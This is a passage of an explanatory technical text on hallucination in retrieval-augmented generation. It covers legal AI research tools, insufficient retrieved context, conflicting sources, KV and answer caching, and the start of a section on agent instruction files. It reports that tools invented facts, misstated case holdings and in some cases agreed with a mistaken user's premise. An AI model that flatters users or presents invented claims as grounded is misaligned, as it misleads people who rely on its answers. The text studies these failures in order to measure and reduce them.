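Legal research should suit RAG well, since its sources are in large, edited databases and lawyers expect citations. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content. Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested these claims in spring 2024.

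They wrote or collected 202 questions: 80 on general legal research, including bar exam questions, 70 on law that varies by place or has changed over time, 22 with a false premise, and 30 on simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. They registered the questions publicly before the evaluation so that nobody could suspect them of choosing ones the tools had failed. They pasted each question by hand into Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, and also gave it to GPT-4 without retrieval. People with legal training graded every response. Another grader, working only from the written criteria, rescored 48 responses and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them.

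The grading assesses correctness and grounding separately. A response counts as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support its claim. Correct responses with valid citations count as accurate, while refusals and correct responses without citations count as incomplete. The citation rule is stricter than usual because the source must also be law that applies, so a tool that accurately reports an overruled case has hallucinated.

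| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others, and it changes the ranking. Ask Practical Law AI ties with Lexis+ AI at 17% only because it seldom gives a complete answer. It searches articles by the company's own lawyers rather than case law, so it often finds no answer. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error. With 202 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 23% for a rate of 17%, and 27% to 40% for a rate of 33%.

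GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions. The comparison with the products doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the products may use other models and the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably encouraged it to guess.

The vendors objected to the study. Its first version covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, and a Thomson Reuters spokesman said the researchers should have used the Westlaw tool. The researchers answered that the company had denied them access, as Lerner reported for Law360 Pulse. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied that the company's internal tests on real customer questions showed about 90% accuracy, and that the study included kinds of question the company rarely or never sees.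 LexisNexis pointed to its lead over its competitor and to a newer version with better retrieval. It also restated its promise as "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". That seems to mean that the links lead to real documents, a standard the answer about Judge Wilgarten would meet.

Dahn's point about the questions has some merit. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones and say that their rates don't estimate how often tools fail in daily use. Their results are enough to refute the claim that the tools are "hallucination-free", but a law firm can't use them to predict how many of its own queries will go wrong. It can't use a company's internal accuracy figure for that either if nobody outside the company has seen the test questions.

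The closest thing to a retest is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which put 200 questions from law firms to three smaller legal products and to ChatGPT with web search in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had produced them. The legal products scored 78% to 81% on accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. On the overall score, which also covers citations and presentation, the four products scored 74% to 78% and a group of practising lawyers scored 69%. These scores are averages that can include partial credit, so 80% does not mean that one answer in five was false. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. The results are therefore not evidence of progress since the Stanford test. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*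 (August 2026) still gives the Stanford figure of hallucinations in about one query in six.

In a randomized trial of 127 law students described by LLRX, students using Vincent AI, a RAG tool, produced about as many hallucinations as students with no AI. Students using a reasoning model without retrieval wrote better analysis but introduced more hallucinations. In April 2026, a US appeals court found errors in a brief whose author had used CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). A single case can't establish an error rate, but it suggests that lawyers using the newer products still need to check what they file.

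### When the search misses the evidence

Magesh and colleagues also traced the hallucinated responses to their likely causes. A response can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
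| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The shares are outsiders' judgments, and for Lexis+ AI they rest on only about 34 responses. Still, the products clearly have different problems. Better search would help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, which often retrieved the right documents but misread them.

Finding the evidence can require expertise. One bar exam question asks whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The legal research tool Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, because it matched the question's wording about dismissal. A lawyer would have seen that the issue was negligence and searched for that.

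Retrieval can miss an answer because the search failed or because the collection doesn't contain it. If a person can find the answer in the collection by hand, the search needs fixing. If not, somebody has to write or buy the missing document. Preloading a small collection into the context avoids search failures but doesn't fill gaps in the collection.

### When the passages are relevant but insufficient

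A retrieved passage can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which laboratory housed the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that explains what a 404 error is and why it occurs would score high in a similarity search, but it doesn't name the laboratory, which another passage identifies as CERN.

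Joren and colleagues made this distinction precise. A question and its retrieved text have sufficient context if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the true answer, so a live system can use it. However, text that supports a wrong answer also counts as sufficient. For example, last year's returns page is sufficient for the answer "30 days", even if the returns period has since changed.

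To measure the effect, people labelled the text as sufficient in 63 of 115 hard question-and-text pairs and insufficient in the other 52. Five models then answered the questions.

| Model | Sufficient text: wrong | Sufficient text: declined | Insufficient text: wrong | Insufficient text: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
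| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

All five models were wrong more often when the text was insufficient, but only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a difference too large to attribute to chance. The models date from 2024 and the groups are small (Claude's 3.2% is two answers), so the pattern matters more than the individual figures. Other tools have shown similar behaviour with single documents. LLRX cites a 2025 evaluation in which AI tools invented a liability cap when asked about a contract whose cap had been blacked out.

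Insufficient text was common in standard test sets too. It affected 55.4% of the questions in Musique, which requires combining several facts, and about 23% of those in FreshQA, even though people had picked its source pages by hand.

Retrieved text also seems to make models less willing to decline. Rashtchian and Juan report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Many of the extra answers were right. But Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents, and 66.1% of those for which the documents it received were insufficient. Rashtchian and Juan suggest that any added text raises the model's confidence. Other explanations are possible, since the questions with insufficient documents were probably harder, and the instructions for the runs with documents required a final answer and did not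 mention declining.

A prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels on 93% of the 115 pairs, so it is feasible to check whether the retrieved text is sufficient. But declining to answer whenever it is insufficient would discard many good answers, because on the standard test sets models were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient text. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In others, the model supplied a missing fact from memory.

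Joren and colleagues combined a label for whether the retrieved text was sufficient with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and had the system decline to answer when the combined score fell below a threshold. For Gemma, this raised accuracy on answered questions by more than 10% compared with using confidence alone on one test set, at the most cautious settings, but did not raise it on another. They had less success training a small Mistral model on examples in which a fifth of the answers, chosen from cases with insufficient text, read "I don't know". The model's share of wrong answers on Musique rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

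A team with a test set of known answers can sort its failures more easily by checking whether the correct answer appears word for word in the retrieved text. This check agreed with the human labels 81% of the time.

### When sources conflict

Retrieved passages can contradict each other or what the model learned in training. Legal passages often contradict each other because databases keep overruled cases alongside the decisions that overruled them. Lexis+ AI described a rule on vehicle searches from the case *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it, as support. Westlaw once stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do.

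A safeguard may have made some of these errors harder to catch. Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw Westlaw's system state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the system writes the text first, then adds citations and leaves out any with a red flag. If so, readers get no citation for the claims that are most likely to be false.

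Retrieved documents can conflict with a model's stored knowledge when the world changes after training. LLRX describes an administrative law exam in which OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, a rule on how far courts defer to government agencies. The Supreme Court had overruled it in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended, so the model lacked the new decision. If a search had supplied it, one passage would have contradicted decades of training text that treated *Chevron* as the law. Magesh and colleagues expect models to follow their training in some such cases, but they did not test this.

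When a retrieved passage contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may follow either one, as findings by Augenstein and by Cheng and colleagues show. Experimenters often create this conflict by replacing the correct name in a passage with a wrong one. A model that repeats the wrong name fails the test, but a retailer that has just changed a policy wants the model to follow the document. Training or instructing a model to always follow the documents therefore corrects outdated answers but makes the model more vulnerable to bad documents.

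Resolving as many conflicts as possible before the documents reach the model is safer. The retailer can remove superseded pages from the search index and print the effective date on every remaining chunk. A sufficiency check may catch some of the remaining conflicts, because Joren and colleagues count contradictory text as insufficient unless it also contains a way to choose between the answers, such as a date. But the check can't catch an outdated page if it is retrieved without a conflicting one.

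### When the model misreports the evidence

A model can receive the right passage and still give a wrong answer. In the Google test, this happened in 3% to 25% of cases with sufficient text. Joren and colleagues looked at similar cases in the larger test sets. Some involved arithmetic or combining several facts. In others, the source disagreed with the official answer, so the model may have reported the source faithfully. In many cases, they could not find the cause.

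Models can give confident wrong answers even when they have been given the evidence they need. Joren and colleagues cite earlier work showing this, including RAGTruth, a 2024 corpus of hallucinations from retrieval systems. Newer models still misreport sources, as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 did on HalluHard even with web search.

Legal texts are easy to misread because they discuss at length positions that the court rejects. Westlaw's tool reversed the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. U.S.*, describing the Court as having treated the return of collateral as the return of part of a loan. In a case about the online game Second Life, it attributed to the court a promise that the defendant company had made to its players. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had noticed that the Westlaw and Lexis tools would describe how Missouri courts treat temporary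 insanity and cite a case that, on reading, did not support the description.

These errors are harder to spot than invented cases because the link works and the case is real. Improving the search does little to prevent them. A more capable model may help, and so may shorter answers, because they contain fewer claims. Checking each claim against its citation in a separate step can catch some of the remaining errors.

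### Which part to improve first

A simple calculation shows how the failures add up. Let s be the share of questions for which the search finds the evidence, m the share of those that the model misreports, and i the share of the remaining questions for which it invents an answer. The share of answers that fail is

F = s × m + (1 − s) × i

Suppose the retailer's search finds the evidence 90% of the time. When the model has the evidence, it misreports it 5% of the time, and when the evidence is missing, it invents an answer 60% of the time. Assume also that the model never declines to answer when it has the evidence and that its invented answers are never correct by chance. The failure rate is then F = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 10.5%. More than half of the failures come from the 10% of questions for which the search misses the evidence. The retailer could buy a better retriever, which finds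 the evidence 95% of the time, or a model that invents an answer only 10% of the time when the evidence is missing.

| System | Right | Failed | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it is | 85.5% | 10.5% | 4% |
| Better retriever | 90.25% | 7.75% | 2% |
| Model that invents less | 85.5% | 5.5% | 9% |
| Both changes | 90.25% | 5.25% | 4.5% |

The more cautious model, which invents less, nearly halves the failures but adds no right answers, while the better retriever prevents fewer failures but gives more customers the right answer. With a score of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a declined question and −c for a wrong answer, the cautious model is the better purchase if c exceeds about 2.1. Once the retailer has that model, the better retriever lowers the failure rate by only another quarter of a percentage point, and its main benefit is the additional right answers.

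The rates measured for Gemini 1.5 Pro lead to a different choice. With 14.3% misreported and 40.4% invented, a search that finds the evidence 90% of the time gives a failure rate of 16.9%, of which misreporting causes 12.9 points. The better retriever would lower the total to 15.6%, the cut in invention would lower it to 13.9%, and halving the misreporting would lower it to 10.5%.

The retailer therefore needs its own values for s, m and i, which it can get by labelling a sample of logged questions for sufficiency and grading the answers. The rate of invention is the hardest to estimate precisely. If only 20 of 200 questions lack evidence and the model invents answers to 12 of them, the true rate could be from 39% to 78%. The retailer can get more cases by removing the relevant page from a test copy of the collection and asking the same questions again.

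## Caching: preloaded documents, reused computation and reused answers

A retailer with forty pages of policies could give the model all of them with every question instead of searching for the relevant sections. The model would then always receive the section on opened laptops. But processing forty pages for each question is slow and expensive unless the system caches the work, meaning that it stores the result and reuses it. Engineers use "caching" for four practices that affect answers in very different ways.

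| Practice | What the system stores | When it reuses it | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prefix reuse | Intermediate results for the start of a prompt | A new prompt starts with exactly the same tokens | None in principle |
| Cache-augmented generation (CAG) | Intermediate results for a whole small collection | Every question about the collection | Removes search errors, but the model has to find the evidence in a long text |
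| Chunk-level KV reuse | Intermediate results for each chunk, computed separately | The search returns the chunk again, in any position | Approximates normal processing and can lower quality |
| Semantic answer cache | Finished answers | A new question resembles an old one | Returns old text, which may be wrong or out of date |

The term "CAG" is used for two different methods. *Don't Do RAG* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for preloading a whole collection, while *CoinRAG* (2026) uses "standard CAG" for stored computation on chunks that a search still has to find. A team offered a CAG product should ask which method it uses.

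### Why reusing an identical prefix is exact

The intermediate results are called keys and values. A model has many layers, and each layer updates a vector for every token. To do so, it multiplies the token's vector by three matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another token's key shows how relevant the other token is, and the value is the information it contributes. For the token at position i, the attention weight on an earlier token j is

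aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d), with m running from 1 to i,

where d is the number of entries in a key. The layer then adds the weighted sum of the values, aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ, to the token's vector.

The sum stops at i because a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. Nothing that comes later in the prompt can change the keys and values of the returns policy at the start. A system can therefore store them in a KV cache and process only the new part of the next prompt. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache*, write this as an equality for a prompt X of L tokens, of which the first s are in the cache:

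LLM(X[1…L]) = LLM(X[s+1…L], given KV[1…s]).

In practice, hardware may do the arithmetic in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences can occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model outputs.

The savings are large because prompts with retrieved documents are long and the answers are often short. In the Musique question set, prompts averaged 17,000 tokens, answers averaged fewer than 5, and processing the prompt took over 95% of the time.

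Exact prefix reuse doesn't reduce hallucination, since a model that misreads a page without the cache will also misread it with the cache. It doesn't cause stale answers either, because when someone edits a document, the tokens no longer match and the system recomputes everything from the edit onwards. For the same reason, a prompt that begins with the current time gains almost nothing from the cache. Fixed instructions and stable documents should come first, and the customer's question last. Retrieved chunks also need a consistent order, since five chunks can appear in 120 different orders. *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shah, 2026) sorts them by document number so that the same set always produces the same prefix.

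### Why joining separately processed chunks is not

Chunk-level reuse computes the keys and values for every chunk in advance, then joins the ones for the chunks that a search returns. This allows much more reuse, but each chunk has been processed without the others. Suppose one chunk ends with the heading "Opened laptops and phones" and the next begins "For these items, the period is 14 days." When the chunks are processed together, "these items" attends to the heading, so its vector carries information about laptops. That information is missing when the second chunk is processed alone.

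In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position, so the stored ones are correct once software renumbers the positions. From the second layer on, the stored keys and values differ from those that normal processing would produce, and Wang and colleagues found that the difference grows from layer to layer. The customer's question can still attend to both chunks, but the stored keys and values don't reflect how the chunks relate to each other.

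On Musique, this lowered the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by up to 55%. An earlier fix, CacheBlend, recomputes a small share of the tokens with full attention. With 15% recomputed, a 7-billion-parameter model did only about as well on two test sets as a 3-billion-parameter model with normal processing. Wang and colleagues improve on this by processing each chunk in advance together with similar ones, and by using the question to choose which tokens to recompute. Their F1 scores were up to 70% higher than those of earlier methods, and the first token arrived 2.7 to 9.4 times sooner than with normal processing. Long prompts may remain a problem. *Fine-Tuning a KV Cache Concatenation-Aware Model or Recomputing KV Caches?* (2026) reports that accuracy with existing methods falls consistently as the context grows, and reuse saves the most on long contexts.

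Prompt logs do not reveal this kind of error, because the prompt contains the right passage and the mistake looks like ordinary misreading. A team that uses chunk-level reuse should rerun failed questions several times with reuse switched off. If the errors largely disappear, the cache is the likely cause.

### Preloading a whole collection

In the original CAG experiments, from December 2024, Chan and colleagues loaded a set of documents into Llama 3.1 8B, stored the KV cache, and reused it for every question about the set. After each answer, they removed the question and answer from the end of the cache. The questions came from SQuAD, where one passage contains the answer, and HotPotQA, where the model has to combine several documents.

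The researchers compared CAG with two retrieval systems that used the same model. One searched by keyword (BM25) and the other by embeddings from OpenAI, and each gave the model its top 1, 3, 5 or 10 passages. The table shows each system's best setting. The scores are BERTScores, which measure how similar an answer is to the reference answer by comparing the embeddings of their words.

| Test set | Length in tokens | Keyword search | Embedding search | CAG |
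|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, 16 documents | 21,000 | 0.768 | 0.758 | 0.795 |
| HotPotQA, 32 documents | 43,000 | 0.763 | 0.743 | 0.782 |
| HotPotQA, 64 documents | 85,000 | 0.754 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| SQuAD, 3 documents | 21,000 | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.770 |
| SQuAD, 4 documents | 32,000 | 0.730 | 0.731 | 0.738 |
| SQuAD, 7 documents | 50,000 | 0.766 | 0.759 | 0.773 |

CAG scored highest in five of the six settings, though its lead on SQuAD was less than 0.01 each time. Keyword search did better on the largest HotPotQA set, which was well over 32,000 tokens long. Chan and colleagues give 32,000 tokens as the model's effective limit, although its context window holds 128,000.

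These scores are a poor measure of fabrication. "You can return it within 30 days" and "You can return it within 14 days" differ in one token, so they score as very similar even if one of them is false. A correct answer in different words can score lower than the false one. The average similarity also doesn't show how many answers contained an invented detail. Every question came with documents that contained the answer, so the experiment did not test what the model does when the collection has no answer.

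The speed results are clearer. On the largest HotPotQA set, an answer took 2.3 seconds with the stored cache and 92 seconds when the model reprocessed the same text. Keyword search with three passages took 0.7 seconds and was faster than CAG at all three sizes. Preloading also uses memory. By Wang and colleagues' figures, the keys and values for 27,000 tokens take about 1.4 gigabytes in a 7-billion-parameter model.

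Later work measured fabrication directly. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about supplied documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy at the longer length, but one model lost none, so the median is a poor guide to any particular model. Most models also made up answers more often when asked about things that don't appear in the documents. The share of these questions that got made-up answers rose from 42% to 54% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 3% to 12% for GLM 4.5 Air.

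*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) comes closer to comparing preloading with perfect retrieval. It gave three models the same evidence either inside a long text or on its own. All three benefited less from the evidence as the long text grew. The Qwen models recovered almost all of the benefit when they received the evidence alone, which suggests that their main difficulty was finding and using it among the other text. Gemma 3 12B still had some trouble with the evidence alone. A real search does not always find the evidence, so this comparison favours retrieval.

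In the retailer's example, the system with retrieval failed on 10.5% of questions. Preloading puts the evidence in the context every time, so it is better if the model fails on less than 10.5% of questions with the long text. The model misreported 5% of the short passages it received, so preloading would still be better if the long text doubled that rate to 10%. Retrieval would be better if the long text raised the rate to 15%, an increase of 10 percentage points like the one the median model showed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

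### Length, position and competing text

Accuracy also depends on where the evidence is in the context. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), the 2024 study *Lost in the Middle* by Nelson Liu and colleagues found that six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, used information best when it was at the beginning or end of the context, and that accuracy fell by more than 30% when it was in the middle.

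Some newer models still show this pattern, even with short contexts. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options, on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. All three were least accurate when the sentence with the answer was near the middle of the text.

At greater lengths, the loss depends heavily on the task. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens and averaged each score over all lengths up to a limit. When the limit rose from 128,000 tokens to a million, GPT-5.2's score fell from 88 to 47 for retrieval and from 75 to 31 for question answering, but stayed at 98 for learning from examples in the prompt. Looking things up in preloaded documents most resembles retrieval and question answering, the two tasks that suffered most. The loss also varied by model, with Claude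 Opus 4.6 losing 8.5% of its overall score and GLM-4.7 without reasoning losing 60.5%. Some of these losses reflect missing text rather than inattention, because *ATLAS* cut the middle out of any text that exceeded a model's window.

The best current models have largely overcome the retrieval problem. In September 2026, the programmer and blogger Willison reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at up to a million on an eight-needle test, which hides eight related items in a long text. Huang and colleagues used an eight-needle test from OpenAI for their retrieval scores.

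Tasks that combine many facts still get harder as the text gets longer. GraphWalks tests whether a model can trace connections through a long list of links. On one version of the task, Claude Mythos 5's score fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, according to Anthropic figures given on the website Agentpedia. A preloaded handbook may therefore work well for "How long is the return period?" and less well for "Which of our policies mention the return period?"

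Context length may not be the main cause. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) filled contexts of up to 32,000 tokens with either neutral text or statements in the same format as the evidence. Across 126,473 trials on five models, attention on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how well the models predicted the right answer, while length explained 2% to 8%.

This can happen because attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose the evidence contributes 1 to the sum in the denominator of the attention formula, and each of 30,000 neutral tokens contributes 0.00001, or 0.3 in total. The evidence then gets 1/1.3, or 77% of the attention. If three similar passages also contribute 0.8 each, its share falls to 1/3.7, or 27%. In a preloaded handbook, last year's returns page is similar to the current one in this way, so deleting it will probably help more than deleting the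 same number of tokens from the chapter on gift cards.

### Reusing finished answers

A semantic answer cache returns a stored answer when the similarity between the embeddings of the new question and an old one is above a threshold. The model then doesn't have to generate a new answer, but similar questions can need different answers. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives the example of "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription".

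The test used about 210,000 replayed requests from two public data sets, one of chat prompts and one of web searches. Both rates in the table are shares of all requests.

| Similarity threshold | Chat: from cache | Chat: wrong | Search: from cache | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

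The error rates at high thresholds are overstated. After a human check of the labels, Xin and Abouelseoud estimate that about 80% of the supposed errors with a similarity between 0.97 and 0.99 were reusable answers. Errors do fall from the top row to the bottom, but much of the drop comes from using the cache less.

A second model can check borderline matches before the system returns the cached answers. A perfect checker could have raised the share of requests answered from the cache by 21 to 28 percentage points at the same error rate. A small off-the-shelf checker gained at most 3.1 points on chat prompts, and on searches it mostly did worse than a stricter threshold. After training on borderline pairs from the same data, it did better than the threshold in all 18 comparisons across three data sets. Requiring both questions to have the same verb did not help. For example, "convert audio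 to video" and "convert video to audio" have the same verb but different meanings.

Such a checker can also become outdated. Xin and Abouelseoud tested one on three and a half years of tweets to Comcast's support account. The share of borderline questions that the stored answer fitted was 1.0% during the training period and 5.2% later. Training made the checker worse at separating good matches from bad ones. Its AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training helped on Amazon's support tweets, where that share stayed about the same. A simple statistical test on the labels detected the shift at Comcast and raised no false alarm for Amazon.

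An operator can also set a limit on wrong answers and adjust the cache to stay within it. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, found that a fixed threshold of 0.97 broke such limits in 6 of 15 tests, once by a factor of ten. Tuning a threshold on the first tenth of the traffic was no safer when topics changed later, and in one test it allowed more than eleven times the permitted errors. Their system, Surplus, stayed within the limit in all 15 tests. With at most 1% wrong answers, it served 26% of chat prompts but only 7% of searches from the cache.

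Surplus keeps checking itself by sending a random share φ of the questions it could answer from the cache to the model anyway. If A of these audits show that the stored answer was wrong, the estimated number of wrong answers that users received is

A × (1 − φ) / φ.

If audits cover 5% of cached answers and find 10 errors, the other 95% contain an estimated 190 wrong answers. The estimate remains unbiased when traffic changes, and a team can add such audits to any answer cache. In live use, however, a cached answer usually counts as wrong only if it disagrees with the model's fresh answer, so the audits miss mistakes that the model makes both times.

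### Checking the evidence before reusing an answer

Comparing questions can't reveal that a policy has changed since the system stored the answer. Shah's GroundedCache therefore runs the document search first and reuses an answer only if it passes four checks, or gates:

- **Query similarity:** the new question's embedding is close enough to the old one's.
- **Evidence overlap:** the two searches returned largely the same chunks.
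- **Version match:** the chunks they share have not changed.
- **Lexical support:** enough of the answer's words, 60% by default, appear in the newly retrieved chunks.

If any gate fails, the model writes a new answer. In May 2026, Shah tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six workloads of 200 queries each. The main measure was the unsafe-served rate, the share of all queries that received a wrong answer from the cache. These are the results on HotpotQA, where the naive cache checked only whether the questions were similar:

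| Workload | Naive: from cache | Naive: unsafe | Gated: from cache | Gated: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats of earlier questions | 41% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| Paraphrases | 40% | 22% | 4% | 0% |
| Near misses: similar questions that need other documents | 62% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Document drift: repeats after numbers in the sources changed | 62% | 35% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Many questions about one long document | 41% | 15% | 6% | 0% |
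| Small collection, all of it in the context | 41% | 15% | 6% | 0% |

In the drift test, the naive cache answered 62% of queries, and 56% of those answers were wrong, so about 35% of all queries got a wrong cached answer. The gates eliminated wrong cached answers but also reduced cache use to 0.5%, or one query out of 200.

The unsafe-served rate mixes errors caused by reuse with errors the model made in the first place. In the exact repeats, the question was identical and the documents had not changed, yet 15% of queries counted as unsafe. The original answers must already have failed the comparison with the reference answer, and the cache repeated them. The rate also doesn't count wrong answers that the model writes afresh. A system without a cache therefore scores 0% however often it is wrong, and a gated rate of 0% doesn't mean that every user got a right answer.

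Subtracting the original errors gives a rough estimate of the harm from drift. Among answers from the naive cache, 37% were wrong for exact repeats and 56% were wrong after the documents changed. If the original answers were equally bad in both tests, the changes account for about 12 of the 35 points. But answers to paraphrases were also wrong 56% of the time with unchanged documents, so this estimate is uncertain. The result of zero errors on near misses is also suspicious, because a naive cache that answers 62% of these queries from other questions should make many errors. Most likely, the test had no reference answers for these queries.

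Removing the lexical support gate raised the average unsafe-served rate by 12.5 points, while removing the version or evidence gate made no difference. A retailer should still keep the version gate, because the lexical gate ignores words of fewer than three characters, which includes most two-digit numbers. If the old answer is "Return opened laptops within 30 days" and the new page changes 30 to 14, every word the lexical gate counts still matches, and only the version gate can stop the old answer.

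The gates also removed most of the speed gain. A typical query took 1.09 seconds with no cache, 0.56 with the naive cache and 1.05 with all the gates. Shah attributes much of the lost reuse to a flaw in the version check, which reacted to small differences in the model's wording even when the evidence was identical. Shah expects a fix to restore that reuse.

On mtRAG, a set of multi-turn conversations, the gates cut the unsafe-served rate after document changes from 51.5% to 1.5%. But in most of the workloads, more than half of the few answers that still came from the cache were wrong. Questions such as "And if I opened it?" depend on the conversation, and Shah concludes that answer caches should largely stay off in such settings.

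A milder option is to reuse search results instead of answers. Bergman, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Approximate Caching for Faster Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reuse the list of documents found for a similar earlier question and let the model write a new answer from them. This cut search time by up to 59% on one test set and 71% on another, with little or no loss of accuracy. The repeated questions differed from the originals only by a few words added in front, so the tests did not cover similarly worded questions that need different answers. A reused list can also omit documents added since it was saved.

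### Choosing between retrieval, preloading and answer reuse

The choice depends on how large the collection is, how often it changes and how serious an error would be. A team can settle these questions in that order.

1. **Measure the collection.** Forty pages of 500 words come to about 26,000 tokens, which is worth trying to preload. A catalogue of 50,000 products needs retrieval.

2. **Test preloading at full length.** The advertised window is only an upper limit. Run the same questions with preloading and with retrieval, move the relevant page to the beginning, middle and end, and include questions that the collection can't answer. Choose preloading if it fails less often, at a cost and speed the service can accept.

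3. **Separate stable content from changing content.** A preloaded collection is a snapshot, so someone has to rebuild the cache after every edit. Annual policies suit this, but stock levels and order status need a live lookup. Agrawal and Kumar (2025), in *Enhancing Cache-Augmented Generation (CAG) with Adaptive Contextual Compression for Scalable Knowledge Integration*, propose a hybrid that preloads the stable core and searches only when the core doesn't cover the question. The hybrid needs a test of its own, because the model may answer from an old preloaded page without searching.

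4. **Decide whether answer reuse pays.** At a threshold of 0.99, the search cache above served 10.9 of every 100 requests and got 1.37 wrong. If a model call costs one cent, the cache saves about 11 cents per 100 requests, so it pays only if a wrong answer costs less than 8 cents. Even if just a fifth of those errors are real, the limit is 40 cents. A mistaken refund promise costs far more. Answer reuse fits frequent, harmless questions such as opening hours, and it should exclude anything that depends on the customer's account or the earlier conversation.

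5. **Store versions and an expiry time with each answer.** Record which documents and versions support the answer, along with the region and language it applies to. When a document changes, delete every answer that relies on it. This doesn't cover a new page that overrides an old one, because the stored answer has no link to the new page. An expiry time limits the damage. If customers ask a question five times an hour and answers expire after 24 hours, a missed change can produce up to 120 wrong answers. With a one-hour limit, it can produce about five.

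6. **Audit the cache in use.** Send a random share of cacheable questions to the model, compare the answers, and have a person check a sample of them against the current documents. Shorten the expiry time or switch the cache off if the estimated number of wrong answers exceeds the limit.

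## Writing instruction files and testing whether they help

A coding agent begins each session with an empty context window. Someone has to tell it again that the retailer's returns service has its own test command, or that the payment code is off limits. An instruction file supplies this information every time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads CLAUDE.md, and OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md, a format many other agents share. Teams usually keep these files in the code repository, so everyone on the project gets the same instructions.

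Agents generally follow instruction files, but controlled tests have not found that agents solve more tasks with them. There is hardly any evidence on whether the files reduce hallucination.

### Rules and descriptions

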